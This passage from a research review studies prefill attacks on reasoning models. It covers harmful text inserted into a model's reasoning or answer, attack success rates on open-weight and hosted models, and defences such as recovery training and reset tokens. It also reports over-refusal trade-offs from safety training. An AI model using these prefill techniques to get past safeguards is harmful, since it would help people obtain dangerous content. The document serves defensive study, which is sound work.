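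The same work contains a more useful comparison, though it was made for a different purpose. SEP tests whether a model ignores an unrelated instruction in the data it has to process. The table gives the percentage of these instructions each model ignored with a reminder in the prompt, a similar reminder at the start of the reasoning, or both.

| Model | No reminder | In the prompt | In the reasoning | Both |
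|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 7B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |

The reminder works slightly better inside the reasoning than in the prompt in two models, equally well in the model used for the maps, and worse in QwQ-32B. If the prompt had little effect on the reasoning, the reminder should work far better inside the reasoning. Using both reminders works better than using either one alone in every row, so the prompt clearly still has an effect.

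The position results do not fit a simple attention account either. A safety sentence works best at the start of the reasoning, even though text near the end is closest to the answer and would easily receive attention. On SORRY-Bench, a broader safety benchmark, moving the sentence to the middle or the end lowered refusals of unsafe requests by 10% to 20%. Attention must be involved in some way, since it is how information moves between tokens in these models, but the attention maps are weak evidence that it favours a prefix over a prompt.

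### Where the prefix breaks off

Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, suggest that the effect of a prefix depends on whether its last sentence is finished. An unfinished sentence would concentrate the next-token probabilities on completing it, while a finished one would leave room for a refusal. They propose this hypothesis to explain why some reasoning prefixes had almost no effect by themselves, but they did not measure the probabilities.

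A language model given "The capital of France is" puts nearly all the probability for the next word on "Paris". Once that sentence is complete, the next one could be about almost anything, including a correction.

A model that continues an unfinished sentence could still refuse after finishing it. Ending the prefix mid-sentence can therefore explain why the model doesn't refuse immediately, but its failure to refuse later needs another explanation, such as weak safety training further into the text.

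Other results don't settle whether ending a prefix mid-sentence changes its effect. Peng and colleagues cut their swapped prefixes at 200 words, which would usually fall mid-sentence, so their scores may partly reflect where the text was cut. The safe openings described earlier were complete sentences and steered models strongly, but toward refusal, which is still possible after a complete sentence. In the arithmetic puzzles of *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, including one more operator in the prefix made a large difference, but that operator also gave away part of the solution, so the difference can't be attributed to grammar alone. Testing this directly would require cutting the same text just before and just after a full stop, measuring the next-token probabilities at both points, and comparing the final answers.

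### What models seldom practise

Qi and colleagues also give a reason why ordinary training would rarely teach a model to recover from a harmful opening. People don't naturally write answers that begin to help with something harmful and then refuse, so supervised training seldom includes them. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never gets a penalty for continuing one.

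The probability of a whole output, as shown earlier, is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Training on the model's own rollouts improves the second factor only when the opening actually turns up, and the first factor says how often that is. If a model writes a certain opening once in a million runs, then 100,000 rollouts on the same request will probably not contain it at all. The model could earn a perfect reward and still have no idea what to do after that opening. (In practice it may learn something from similar openings that are less rare.)

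This argument is plausible but largely untested. Qi and colleagues made their models more robust by adding examples of recovery to the training data, but such examples might help regardless of what caused the weakness. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with different numbers of bad openings in their rollouts.

The swap experiments by Peng and colleagues offer a rough test of whether models follow a harmful prefix because they lack practice at recovering from one. Reasoning models should have more practice at recovery in mathematics, where they make many false starts and training favours chains of thought that still reach the right answer. Each of the four larger distilled models received reasoning from the weakest one. On average, their safety scores on harmful requests moved 50% of the way toward the weak model's score, and their accuracy in mathematics moved 42%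 of the way. The second average is imprecise because the mathematical gaps were only 3 to 12 points wide, and these models learned from R1's outputs rather than from their own rollouts. Still, I would expect a larger difference if lack of practice were the main cause. I read the similar figures as evidence for a general tendency to continue the given text, which safety training does too little to counteract.

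### Decisions before any visible reasoning

Ri and colleagues, at Princeton, found that they could predict the outcome from a model's internal state before the model wrote any visible reasoning, whereas the accounts so far treat the written opening as what settles the answer. They recorded the final-layer state, a long list of numbers, at the first token of the chain of thought. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from that state whether the final answer would be a refusal. They tested the probe only on examples not used in training.

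Across the four models, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second probe, which used only the identity of the first word, did little better than chance, so the way these models begin a response evidently doesn't show whether they will refuse, unlike the stock phrases of older chat models. The first probe's signal was weak through most of the user's request and rose sharply near the end of the input.

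The reasoning that followed seldom changed much. Between 15% and 34% of rollouts contained a switch from sentences that leaned toward refusal to sentences that leaned toward compliance, or the reverse. To see whether a switch mattered, Ri and colleagues truncated the reasoning just before and just after it and sampled 100 final answers from each point. The two sets of answers showed no statistically significant difference in 71% to 92% of cases. Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, and turning it on did not improve both safety and helpfulness in any model.

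Safety interventions did not make the reasoning more useful either. As with the safe openings, training methods mostly traded harmful answers against needless refusals. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1 did the opposite to GPT-OSS-20B, lowering over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% and raising harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%. Some trades were smaller, such as SafeKey on Phi-4-Reasoning, which slightly raised harmful compliance and slightly lowered over-refusal. These methods seem to change how readily a model refuses more than they improve its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

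The probe can predict the outcome before the first word, even though 200 words from another model can change it in the swap experiments, because the probe predicts what happens when a model writes its own reasoning. The invented model from earlier gives a certain answer in 1.1% of ordinary runs and in 90% of runs after a rare opening. A probe that always predicted that this answer would not appear would be right in about 99% of ordinary runs and wrong in 90% of the prefilled ones. High accuracy on ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence of what the model does after an opening it would hardly ever write.

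The early signal may also act partly through the text. A model that leans toward refusal writes cautious sentences, and its later reasoning continues from them. Replacing those sentences removes that influence. New continuations nearly always agree after the first 20% of the reasoning, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The model wrote that first 20% itself, so the text would normally match its initial leaning, and either could be responsible for the agreement. Comparing several chains of thought for the same request could separate the two. If some always led to refusal and others always to compliance, the text would have to matter.

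The safe opening that Ri and colleagues tested more than halved Olmo-3-7B-Think's harmful compliance on the same requests, with the same parameters. This is more direct evidence that the early state is better described as a strong leaning than as a final decision.

### How the refusal signal fades

A reasoning prefix can't change the internal states that the model computed while reading the request, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Any information in those states about the request's danger therefore remains available at every later token. This leaves open why the model doesn't make more use of that information when it processes those tokens.

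Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked two signals through an answer prefix, token by token. They used a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes more likely at that point or later in the text. One signal measured how far a state leaned toward words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the other how far it leaned toward words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They expressed each as

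z = (c − μ) / σ,

where c is the raw strength of the signal, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on harmless requests. A value of zero therefore means that the model's state looks the way it does on an average harmless request.

Both signals weakened over the course of the prefix. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level for harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above that level and stayed detectable as the model continued. The refusal signal recovered more strongly during generation in failed attacks than in successful ones. This suggests that a model can keep representing a request as harmful while its tendency to refuse disappears, which would explain how an early leaning can persist without determining the answer.

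To test whether the refusal signal matters, Yang, Zhao and Li built a defence that records both signals just before the prefix and pushes the model's state back toward refusal whenever the refusal signal falls too low. On three models, the defence cut the success rate of attacks with a fixed answer prefix from 54.1–89.0% to at most 3.8%. With 500 prefilled tokens, the success rate fell from 83.0–94.0% to at most 2.5%. Over-refusal rose by 0 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the test.

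As a control, they pushed the state in random directions. On StrongREJECT with the fixed prefix, attack success was still 49.5% on Llama 3.1 and 45.4% on Qwen3.5, compared with 1.0% and 0.3% under the real defence, so the direction matters in those two models. On Gemma 4, random directions also reduced attack success to 0.3%, so the results there don't show that restoring refusal in particular helped.

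The experiment shows that strengthening the refusal signal can bring refusals back, but it is weaker evidence that the fading of that signal causes compliance. The lens shows which words a state is likely to produce. A model in the middle of a compliant answer is unlikely to produce "sorry", so part of the fading may be a result of compliance.

Yang and colleagues also tested only answer prefixes, and they turned off reasoning in the Qwen models. After a reasoning prefix, a model may write hundreds of tokens before it answers, and the refusal signal could recover or fade further during that time. Repeating their measurements along a chain of thought that follows a counter-aligned prefix would show which happens.

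## How prefix attacks fare against recent models

The five distilled models in the swap experiments gave many harmful answers without any interference. Newer models refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, so tests on them show more clearly what a prefix adds. Three research groups published such tests in 2026. All three found that answer prefixes work very well on most models that accept them. Success rates for reasoning prefixes ranged from 0% to over 90%, depending on the model, the prefix text and what the judges counted as success.

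### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, ran the largest test. They evaluated 50 open-weight models from six developers on ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A Gemma model that no longer refuses wrote most of the 115 prefixes for each request. The prefixes were tailored to the request but not to the model under attack. The two judge models did not see the prefix, so they rated only what the attacked model added.

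The results come as two rates. Let S(r, a) be 1 if at least one of the five variants of prefix kind a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. Then

- the any-attempt rate is the share of requests for which S(r, a) = 1 for at least one kind a;
- the best-kind rate is the share of requests for which S(r, a) = 1, taken for whichever single kind a scores highest.

The gap between the best-kind rate and the any-attempt rate is wide when different prefixes work on different requests. Suppose one kind of prefix works on requests 1 to 6 out of ten, and another works on requests 5 to 10. The best-kind rate is 60% because each kind works on six requests, and the any-attempt rate is 100% because at least one kind works on every request. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best-kind rate was about 32% and the any-attempt rate was 75%.

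Even the best-kind rate is somewhat inflated, because each request gets five tries and the winning kind is picked after the results are in. If all 23 kinds had a true success rate of 10%, the highest measured rate on 179 requests would typically be about 14% by chance alone. To correct for this, Struppek and colleagues divided the 115 outputs per request in the baseline without prefixes into 23 groups of five and calculated both rates in the same way. Any remaining difference can't come from the number of tries or from picking the best group afterwards.

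The correction matters a lot for some models. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful output for 83% of requests without a prefix, so prefixes can account for only a small part of an any-attempt rate near 100%. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused most reliably without a prefix, but its best-kind rate with one was over 90%.

The baseline repeats the same request 115 times, while the attack uses 115 different prefixes, so some of the attack's any-attempt advantage may come from the variety of attempts. Rewording the request in 115 ways would give a stricter comparison.

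The best kind of prefix succeeded over 90% of the time on four of six large recent models, 74% of the time on GLM-4.7, and well below that on Qwen3-Next Thinking. When a single success across all attempts was enough, rates were close to 100% for nearly all six. These figures come from automated judges, and nobody checked whether the harmful instructions were factually correct. Struppek and colleagues expect that most were, since the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

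### Model size

Struppek and colleagues found that larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones within each of five model families. However, they compared any-attempt rates, most of which were so close to 100% that a moderate difference between sizes would not have shown. In the one family with a clear trend, the Qwen3 Thinking models of July 2025, the larger models were easier to attack.

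Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, similarly found no general relation between size and safety, using a different method. They tested 32 open-weight models with 3 to 235 billion parameters on five sets of harmful requests, and took each model's worst result on each set. Larger Gemma models were safer, while larger models in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families were less safe. Size therefore doesn't look like a promising defence, although models of different sizes also differ in their training.

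### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

For most of the reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues placed the prefix at the start of the chain of thought and let the model continue. In the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models, a successful attack usually produced harmful content in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. The researchers count an attack as successful even when the final answer is a refusal. The harmful content was typically well organised, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning.

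That rule makes sense for open-weight models, but it would overstate the danger for a hosted service that hides the reasoning. It also makes these rates hard to compare with the safety scores from the swap experiments, where the judge read only the final answer and would have rated many of the same outputs safe. The test also limited outputs to 4,096 tokens, so some models may have reached the limit before they could refuse.

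The GPT-OSS models were much harder to steer through their reasoning. The any-attempt rate was 25% with prefixes in the 120-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The rate was at least 99% for both GPT-OSS models when Struppek and colleagues left the reasoning empty and put the prefixes in the answer. That change both removes the model's chance to reason and moves the prefixes, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

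The 25% depended on prefixes that were not written for GPT-OSS. Struppek and colleagues then wrote a prefix that imitated the way the model itself usually begins its reasoning, and success rose to 92.2%. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, an imitation of the model's own reasoning succeeded on 54.8% of requests. The same text succeeded on 83.8% when they ended the reasoning soon after it. This is the cleanest comparison in their work between open and finished reasoning, since the model and the text stay the same. It suggests that Qwen3-Next Thinking uses the remaining reasoning to recover in a fair number of cases. (In a separate test on recent Qwen models, closing the reasoning before the prefix had little effect, because the models mostly went on reasoning anyway.)

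Skipping the reasoning also makes a model less capable. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the MATH500 problems. With its reasoning empty and a prefix in the answer, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every kind of prefix. With the imitation of its own reasoning, its score fell by only 4.8 points. This loss of capability would limit an attacker who needs help with a hard technical problem, but many harmful requests depend mainly on knowledge. The harmful requests tested were mostly of that kind, so the results are weak evidence about specialised work.

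Someone who has a model's weights can also edit them to remove refusals permanently. Struppek and colleagues tested three models edited this way, with five attempts per request and no prefix. Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6% and GPT-OSS-120B to 98.3%. Trying all the prefixes on the unedited models gave roughly the same rates. A defence against prefilling would therefore block only one of the attacks available to people who control the weights, though that attack takes very little skill.

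### Two later releases

FAR.AI has since tested newer open-weight models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (May 2026) report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct harmful request but gave harmful help in 99.6% of cases when they prefilled part of its response. The attack, run on DeepSeek's own hosted service, also relied on access to the system message, a field for standing instructions to the model, so the prefix may not explain the whole effect. "Response" could mean the reasoning or the answer, so the figure can't show whether prefilling one works better than prefilling the other.

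In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, reported a similar result for Moonshot's latest model. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. With the same short text for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. They describe the text as the opening of the model's answer, so it was an answer prefix by the definitions used here. The result is consistent with the 99% for GPT-OSS with an answer prefix, but it is not evidence that a reasoning prefix would work as well. The 99.4% is also a maximum, so the average may be lower.

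Even when a prefix undoes a refusal, it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Moonshot seems to have had something like this in mind when it trained K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training, and that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without such measures. No outside group has verified these scores, and the model still has considerable hacking ability.

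### The same text on either side of the marker

To test whether a text's position matters apart from its content, Li and colleagues wrote text that imitates the start of compliant reasoning and placed it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's output. The tokens were the same in both conditions, and only their order relative to the markers between the two turns changed.

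Placing the text at the end of the user's message raised attack success by an average of 2.8 percentage points when models reasoned first and 5.0 points when they answered directly. Placing it at the start of the model's output raised success by 34.6 and 41.4 points, respectively. Only a few marker tokens separate the two positions, so distance from the end of the input is unlikely to explain the difference. Whether the text is in the user's turn or the model's seems to matter.

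Li and colleagues point out that safety training covers harmful text in the user's message but seldom covers harmful text already in the model's own turn. This would explain why models resist harmful text in the first position and not in the second. It is also consistent with the earlier comparison, in which reminders to ignore unrelated instructions worked about equally well in the prompt and in the reasoning, because those reminders were harmless and models had not learned to resist them. Li and colleagues did not test the explanation by changing the training.

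As in the FAR.AI study, an attack counts as successful here if the reasoning is harmful, even if the final answer is safe. For SORRY-Bench, Li and colleagues also judged the reasoning and the final answer separately, which shows how much this rule matters. The table gives the average percentage of outputs that their judge rated unsafe. It covers the four models with results both without added text and with a reasoning prefix, in the stronger of the two wordings they tried.

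| Part of the output | No prefix | Reasoning prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 10.9 | 30.6 |
| Final answer | 10.8 | 17.0 |
| Either one | 16.3 | 37.4 |

A reasoning prefix raised the overall success rate by 21 points but the rate for final answers by only 6. Across all nine models with detailed results for the prefix, about half of the successful attacks ended in an answer that the judge rated safe. The judge may have wrongly flagged some of the reasoning as harmful, since Li and colleagues found that it flagged reasoning that merely discusses harm slightly too often. They took a majority vote of nine judgements each time, which reduces random errors but doesn't correct a consistent bias.

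GPT-OSS-120B again resisted attacks placed in its reasoning. On AdvBench, the stronger text never succeeded there, but it succeeded on 35.2% of requests when the model answered directly. Struppek and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded less often in the reasoning, at 25% compared with 99% for direct answers. Their rates are higher partly because they allowed 115 attempts per request.

### Reasoning and answer prefixes combined

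Brůna and colleagues tested reasoning and answer prefixes, separately and together, on three models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran 100 harmful requests from AdvBench with and without a harmful reasoning prefix, each combined with no answer prefix, a fixed answer prefix or one written for the request, for a total of six conditions and 1,800 cases. An uncensored model wrote the reasoning, and a fixed closing sentence discouraged the target model from reasoning further.

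The table gives the percentage of requests that received a clearly harmful answer. Where there are two numbers, they are the rates for the two kinds of answer prefix, with the lower rate first.

| Model | No prefix | Reasoning prefix only | Answer prefix only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1 | 1 | 78–83 | 97–99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 0 | 19–56 | 65–76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0–1 |

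The reasoning prefix had no visible effect by itself, but it raised attack success by 14 to 46 points on the two vulnerable models when added to an answer prefix. So the inserted reasoning did influence these models, though it was not enough alone to make them comply.

Only DeepSeek V4 Flash had a real field for editable reasoning. For the other two models, Brůna and colleagues put an imitation reasoning block at the start of the answer, which is technically an answer prefix. The 99% for Gemini is therefore a result for answer prefixes, and the evidence about true reasoning prefixes comes only from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

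DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged all the answers, including its own. One of the researchers rescored by hand 100 of its answers from the condition with reasoning and a fixed answer prefix, and agreed with its scores in 92 cases. This suggests that its scores are fairly reliable for its own answers in that condition, but the researchers did not report a similar check for Gemini's or Claude's answers.

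Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded 1%, although in one condition it started to give harmful content and then stopped in another 8% of its answers. Li and colleagues got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate on AdvBench rose only from 1.9% to 3.5% with a prefix. Brůna and colleagues think Claude's resistance fits with prefill awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone else supplied or altered text presented as its own. Refusal training that reaches further into the answer or a filter outside the model could also produce these numbers, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right by testing through a hosted service.

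The two studies also report similar results for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Li and colleagues' table gives 83.85% on AdvBench with a prefix, though their text attributes this figure to Gemini 3 Pro. Brůna and colleagues found 78% to 83%. Li and colleagues found no effect on GPT-5.2, which stayed at 0.19%. But Brůna and colleagues say that OpenAI's service ignores any opening a user supplies for the model's turn. If so, GPT-5.2 never had to continue from the prefix, and its result shows only that the service blocks this kind of attack.

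### Why reasoning prefixes work in some tests and not others

In the swap experiments, reasoning from another model cut safety scores substantially, even though nobody had written it as an attack. Brůna and colleagues used openly malicious reasoning and found no effect. The table compares tests that used a reasoning prefix without an answer prefix. Its rates follow each study's own rules for counting harm.

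| Test | Harmful without prefix (%) | Harmful with prefix (%) | Source of the prefix | Reasoning after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, DSQwen-32B | 27.8 | 64.9 | Smaller model of the same family | Left open |
| Swap, Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 23.3 | Model of another family | Left open |
| Struppek and colleagues, Qwen3-Next Thinking | Low | 54.8 | Imitation of the model's own reasoning | Left open |
| Same model and text | Low | 83.8 | Imitation of the model's own reasoning | Ended early |
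| Brůna and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 0 | Uncensored model | Written as finished |

Baseline safety probably explains much of the difference, because the effect of an equally strong prefix can be harder to detect in a safer model. The prefix from the weakest model multiplied the odds of a harmful answer (the number of harmful answers per safe one) by about 4.8 for DSQwen-32B and about 6 for Qwen3-4B. If a prefix multiplied the odds by five in a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand requests, the rate would rise to about 0.5%, and a test with 100 requests would still find no harmful answers about 60% of the time.

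The combined condition supports this reading. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, adding the reasoning to an answer prefix raised success from 19% to 65% in one case and from 56% to 76% in the other, multiplying the odds by about 8 and 2.5. The inserted reasoning may therefore have had a similar effect with or without an answer prefix, but the effect became visible only when a prefix had already raised the success rate well above zero. This assumes that the effect on the odds stays roughly constant, which no one has shown. Running several thousand requests, or using requests that the model sometimes answers unaided, would test this assumption.

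A low baseline can't fully explain the result, because Qwen3-Next Thinking also refuses reliably without a prefix, yet it produced harmful output for 54.8% of requests when prefilled. The source of the text also seems to matter. For both GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking, an imitation of the model's own reasoning worked much better than any single kind of general-purpose prefix placed in the reasoning. The reasoning that Brůna and colleagues used came from an unrelated model instructed to be malicious, and probably looked nothing like what DeepSeek V4 Flash writes. Familiar style may explain the difference, but the imitations also differed from the other prefixes in content.

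Whether the reasoning was open or finished is less likely to explain the null result. In the swap experiments, the reasoning broke off after 200 words and the model continued it, whereas Brůna and colleagues tried to close the reasoning. But closing the reasoning made the attack more successful in Qwen3-Next Thinking, so it should also have helped the attacker here if DeepSeek V4 Flash behaves the same way. Brůna and colleagues attribute the null result to the complete sentence at the end of their prefix, but the prefixes of Li and colleagues also end with a complete sentence and still had some effect.

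The counting rule also explains part of the disagreement. The high rates for reasoning prefixes in the FAR.AI study include outputs whose final answer is a refusal. If the other reasoning models resemble those that Li and colleagues examined in detail, counting only final answers would lower these rates considerably. The conflict with the swap experiments would remain, since those counted only final answers and still found large effects.

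None of these studies varies all three factors independently: the model's baseline safety, the source of the text, and whether the reasoning is finished. The swap experiments vary the first two together. Struppek and colleagues vary only the third, using one text on one model, while Li and colleagues keep the text fixed and change where it is placed. A study that separated the factors would give several models of known baseline safety both their own unsafe reasoning and other models', leave the reasoning unfinished in half the cases, and judge the reasoning and the final answer separately. Until someone does this, the near-zero result is best read as applying only to one kind of text on very safe models.

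## Supervised training on recovery and on safe openings

Developers can use prefixes in supervised training to teach a model to recover from a bad opening, by showing it one followed by a correction, or to begin with a good opening. The work on recovery came first, in 2024, and used models that answer without reasoning, so its bad openings are in the answer rather than in a chain of thought.

### Recovery examples

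Qi and colleagues, who had found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, built training examples in which the refusal can start later. Each example combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They keep only the first k tokens of h and put r directly after them. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The text reads oddly because the harmful answer can break off mid-sentence.

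They trained the Llama-2-7B chat model further on 256 of these triplets, together with ordinary instructions x′ and the model's own original answers y′. The loss is

L = 0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, h_≤k)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where E is an average over examples and h_≤k is the part of the harmful answer that they kept. The first term makes a refusal more likely after a harmful opening. The second keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to what it was.

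The model reads the harmful tokens as context, but this loss has no term for predicting them. Leaving tokens out of the loss is called masking. Without it, the model would also be trained to write the harmful opening, which could cause more harm than learning to recover prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes a certain harmful opening once in a thousand runs and continues it harmfully 95% of the time, so that about 0.1% of runs lead to harm. If training with masking reduces the 95% to 10%, harm falls to 0.01% of runs. If training without masking achieves the same reduction but also makes the model write the opening in half of all runs, harm rises to 5%.

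Masking keeps training from directly raising the probability of the harmful opening, but training might still change that probability indirectly because the same parameters produce every token. The ordinary refusals, where k = 0, presumably help keep it low.

The table gives the attack success rate before and after this training. The first four rows use answer prefixes of different lengths, and GCG is the prompt optimisation attack described earlier.

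| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 prefilled tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, same requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

As intended, the model also diverged much more from its base model at later positions in a harmful answer. The gain against GCG was smaller but interesting, because the training contained no prompt attacks. The longest prefix tested was 40 tokens, and the model had trained on prefixes of up to 100, so the test doesn't show what happens beyond the trained range. The model remained vulnerable to further training on harmful data.

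### What recovery training costs

On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's, the trained model's win rate fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, a test on ordinary instructions measures little about over-refusal.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) applied recovery training to five models as a baseline for its own method. The table gives the average success rate of six prompt attacks, the share of 50 XSTest questions that the model answered, and the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

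| Model | Attack success (%) | XSTest questions answered (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2 → 2.2 | 72 → 30 | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9 → 2.2 | 98 → 26 | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9 → 2.6 | 98 → 40 | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5 → 39.6 | 100 → 100 | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 → 9.0 | 94 → 98 | 7.0 → 4.8 |

After training, three of the five models refused most of the XSTest questions. They still answered over 96% of ordinary instructions, so AlpacaEval would probably not have revealed the problem. The training seems to have had little effect on Gemma2-9B. Only Qwen2.5-14B became much safer without refusing more, but its conversation score fell by over two points.

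These results depend on the training settings as well as on the method itself. Coalson and Hong used published models or the original code with its recommended settings, and settings chosen for one model may work poorly for others. Still, training on recovery examples clearly has drawbacks.

### Backtracking with a reset token

When a model recovers from a harmful opening, the user can still read that opening. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) let the model withdraw it by adding a reset token to the vocabulary. When the model produces this token, it starts its answer again, and the software shows the user only the text after the token. The withdrawn text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

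Training has two stages. The supervised stage uses a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe answer at random points until a classifier judges the text before the cut to be unsafe, so that the model has something to react to. The model then learns to produce the reset token and the safe answer after that opening. As with the recovery examples, the loss excludes the unsafe tokens.

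The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In one kind of pair, the preferred output starts unsafely, resets and then gives a safe answer, while the rejected output is the complete unsafe answer. In the other kind, the preferred output is a complete safe answer, while the rejected output starts safely, resets and then turns unsafe. This second kind discourages needless resets.

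It may look as if the preferred output in the first kind of pair teaches the model to write unsafe openings. But this training depends on the difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities. Write u for the unsafe opening, s for the reset and the safe answer, and v for the rest of the unsafe answer. Then

log P(u, s | x) − log P(u, v | x) = log P(s | x, u) − log P(v | x, u).

Both outputs begin with u, so its probability cancels and only the choice after the opening counts. The effect is much the same as masking.

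Zhang and colleagues started from base models without safety training and compared the method with ordinary training on the same data. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,033 requests from four safety benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary, supervised only | Ordinary, both stages | Reset, supervised only | Reset, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
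| Llama-3-8B | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

(The abstract gives a Llama baseline of 6.1%, which doesn't match these figures.) MT-Bench scores hardly fell for Gemma and rose for Llama.

Supervised training alone achieved little because the models rarely used the reset they had been shown. Llama reset on only 0.2% of the requests and answered 4.8% unsafely. Even if every reset had prevented an unsafe answer, resetting would have prevented only about one in 25 potential unsafe answers. After preference training, Llama reset on 49.9% of the requests and Gemma on 60.6%.

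Those reset rates are far higher than the rate of unsafe answers under ordinary training, so most resets can't have prevented an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes withdraw safe text. The models almost never reset on requests unrelated to safety, so they may have learned to reset when a request sounds dangerous at least as much as when their own text has become unsafe.

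On the safety requests, resetting delayed the first useful token by about a second and reduced the speed of useful output by about 12%. A small penalty on the reset token removed most of this slowdown at a similar level of safety, while a large penalty doubled the rate of unsafe answers. Whoever runs the model sets the penalty and can also read the withdrawn text, so a reset token is much better suited to a hosted service than to an open-weight model.

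*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that starting over is also wasteful when one bad phrase in a long document needs fixing. Its method can return to any earlier point and replace only the faulty part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) shortens the procedure further by using one token to identify the kind of violation and another to specify how far to go back. It also moves from demonstrations to reinforcement learning. Reasoning models need these methods less because they can correct themselves in the chain of thought before the answer begins.

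### Training a model to open safely

*SAFEPATH* takes the opposite approach and teaches a reasoning model to start with its safety sentence by itself. For a harmful request x, the loss covers only the eight tokens s_1 to s_8 of that sentence, at the start of the chain of thought:

L_safe = −Σ log P(s_t | x, s_1, …, s_(t−1)), for t = 1 to 8.

The loss ignores whatever the model reasons after the sentence, and the training does not close the reasoning or supply a refusal. A second set of mathematics problems with full solutions can be mixed in to preserve ordinary reasoning. The researchers did this for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model but not for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Because there were so few tokens to learn, training took 1.5 minutes for one model and 4.1 minutes for the other, compared with more than seven hours for each of two methods that supervise whole answers.

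| Test | Distilled Qwen, 7B (%) | Distilled Llama, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 49.2 → 10.4 | 37.3 → 0.0 |
| Attack success, PAIR | 66.3 → 27.5 | 95.0 → 26.3 |
| Attack success, reasoning prefix | 26.2 → 18.6 | 18.1 → 8.6 |
| Correct answers, MATH500 | 94.8 → 94.4 | 90.4 → 84.0 |
| Correct answers, GPQA | 54.6 → 51.0 | 44.4 → 48.0 |

In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. The reasoning-prefix attack used one fixed sentence of agreement.

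Training the model to write the sentence seems to work better than inserting it. In the test by Yang, Yu and colleagues, insertion alone left 24.6% and 10.5% of answers harmful, with the same starting rates.

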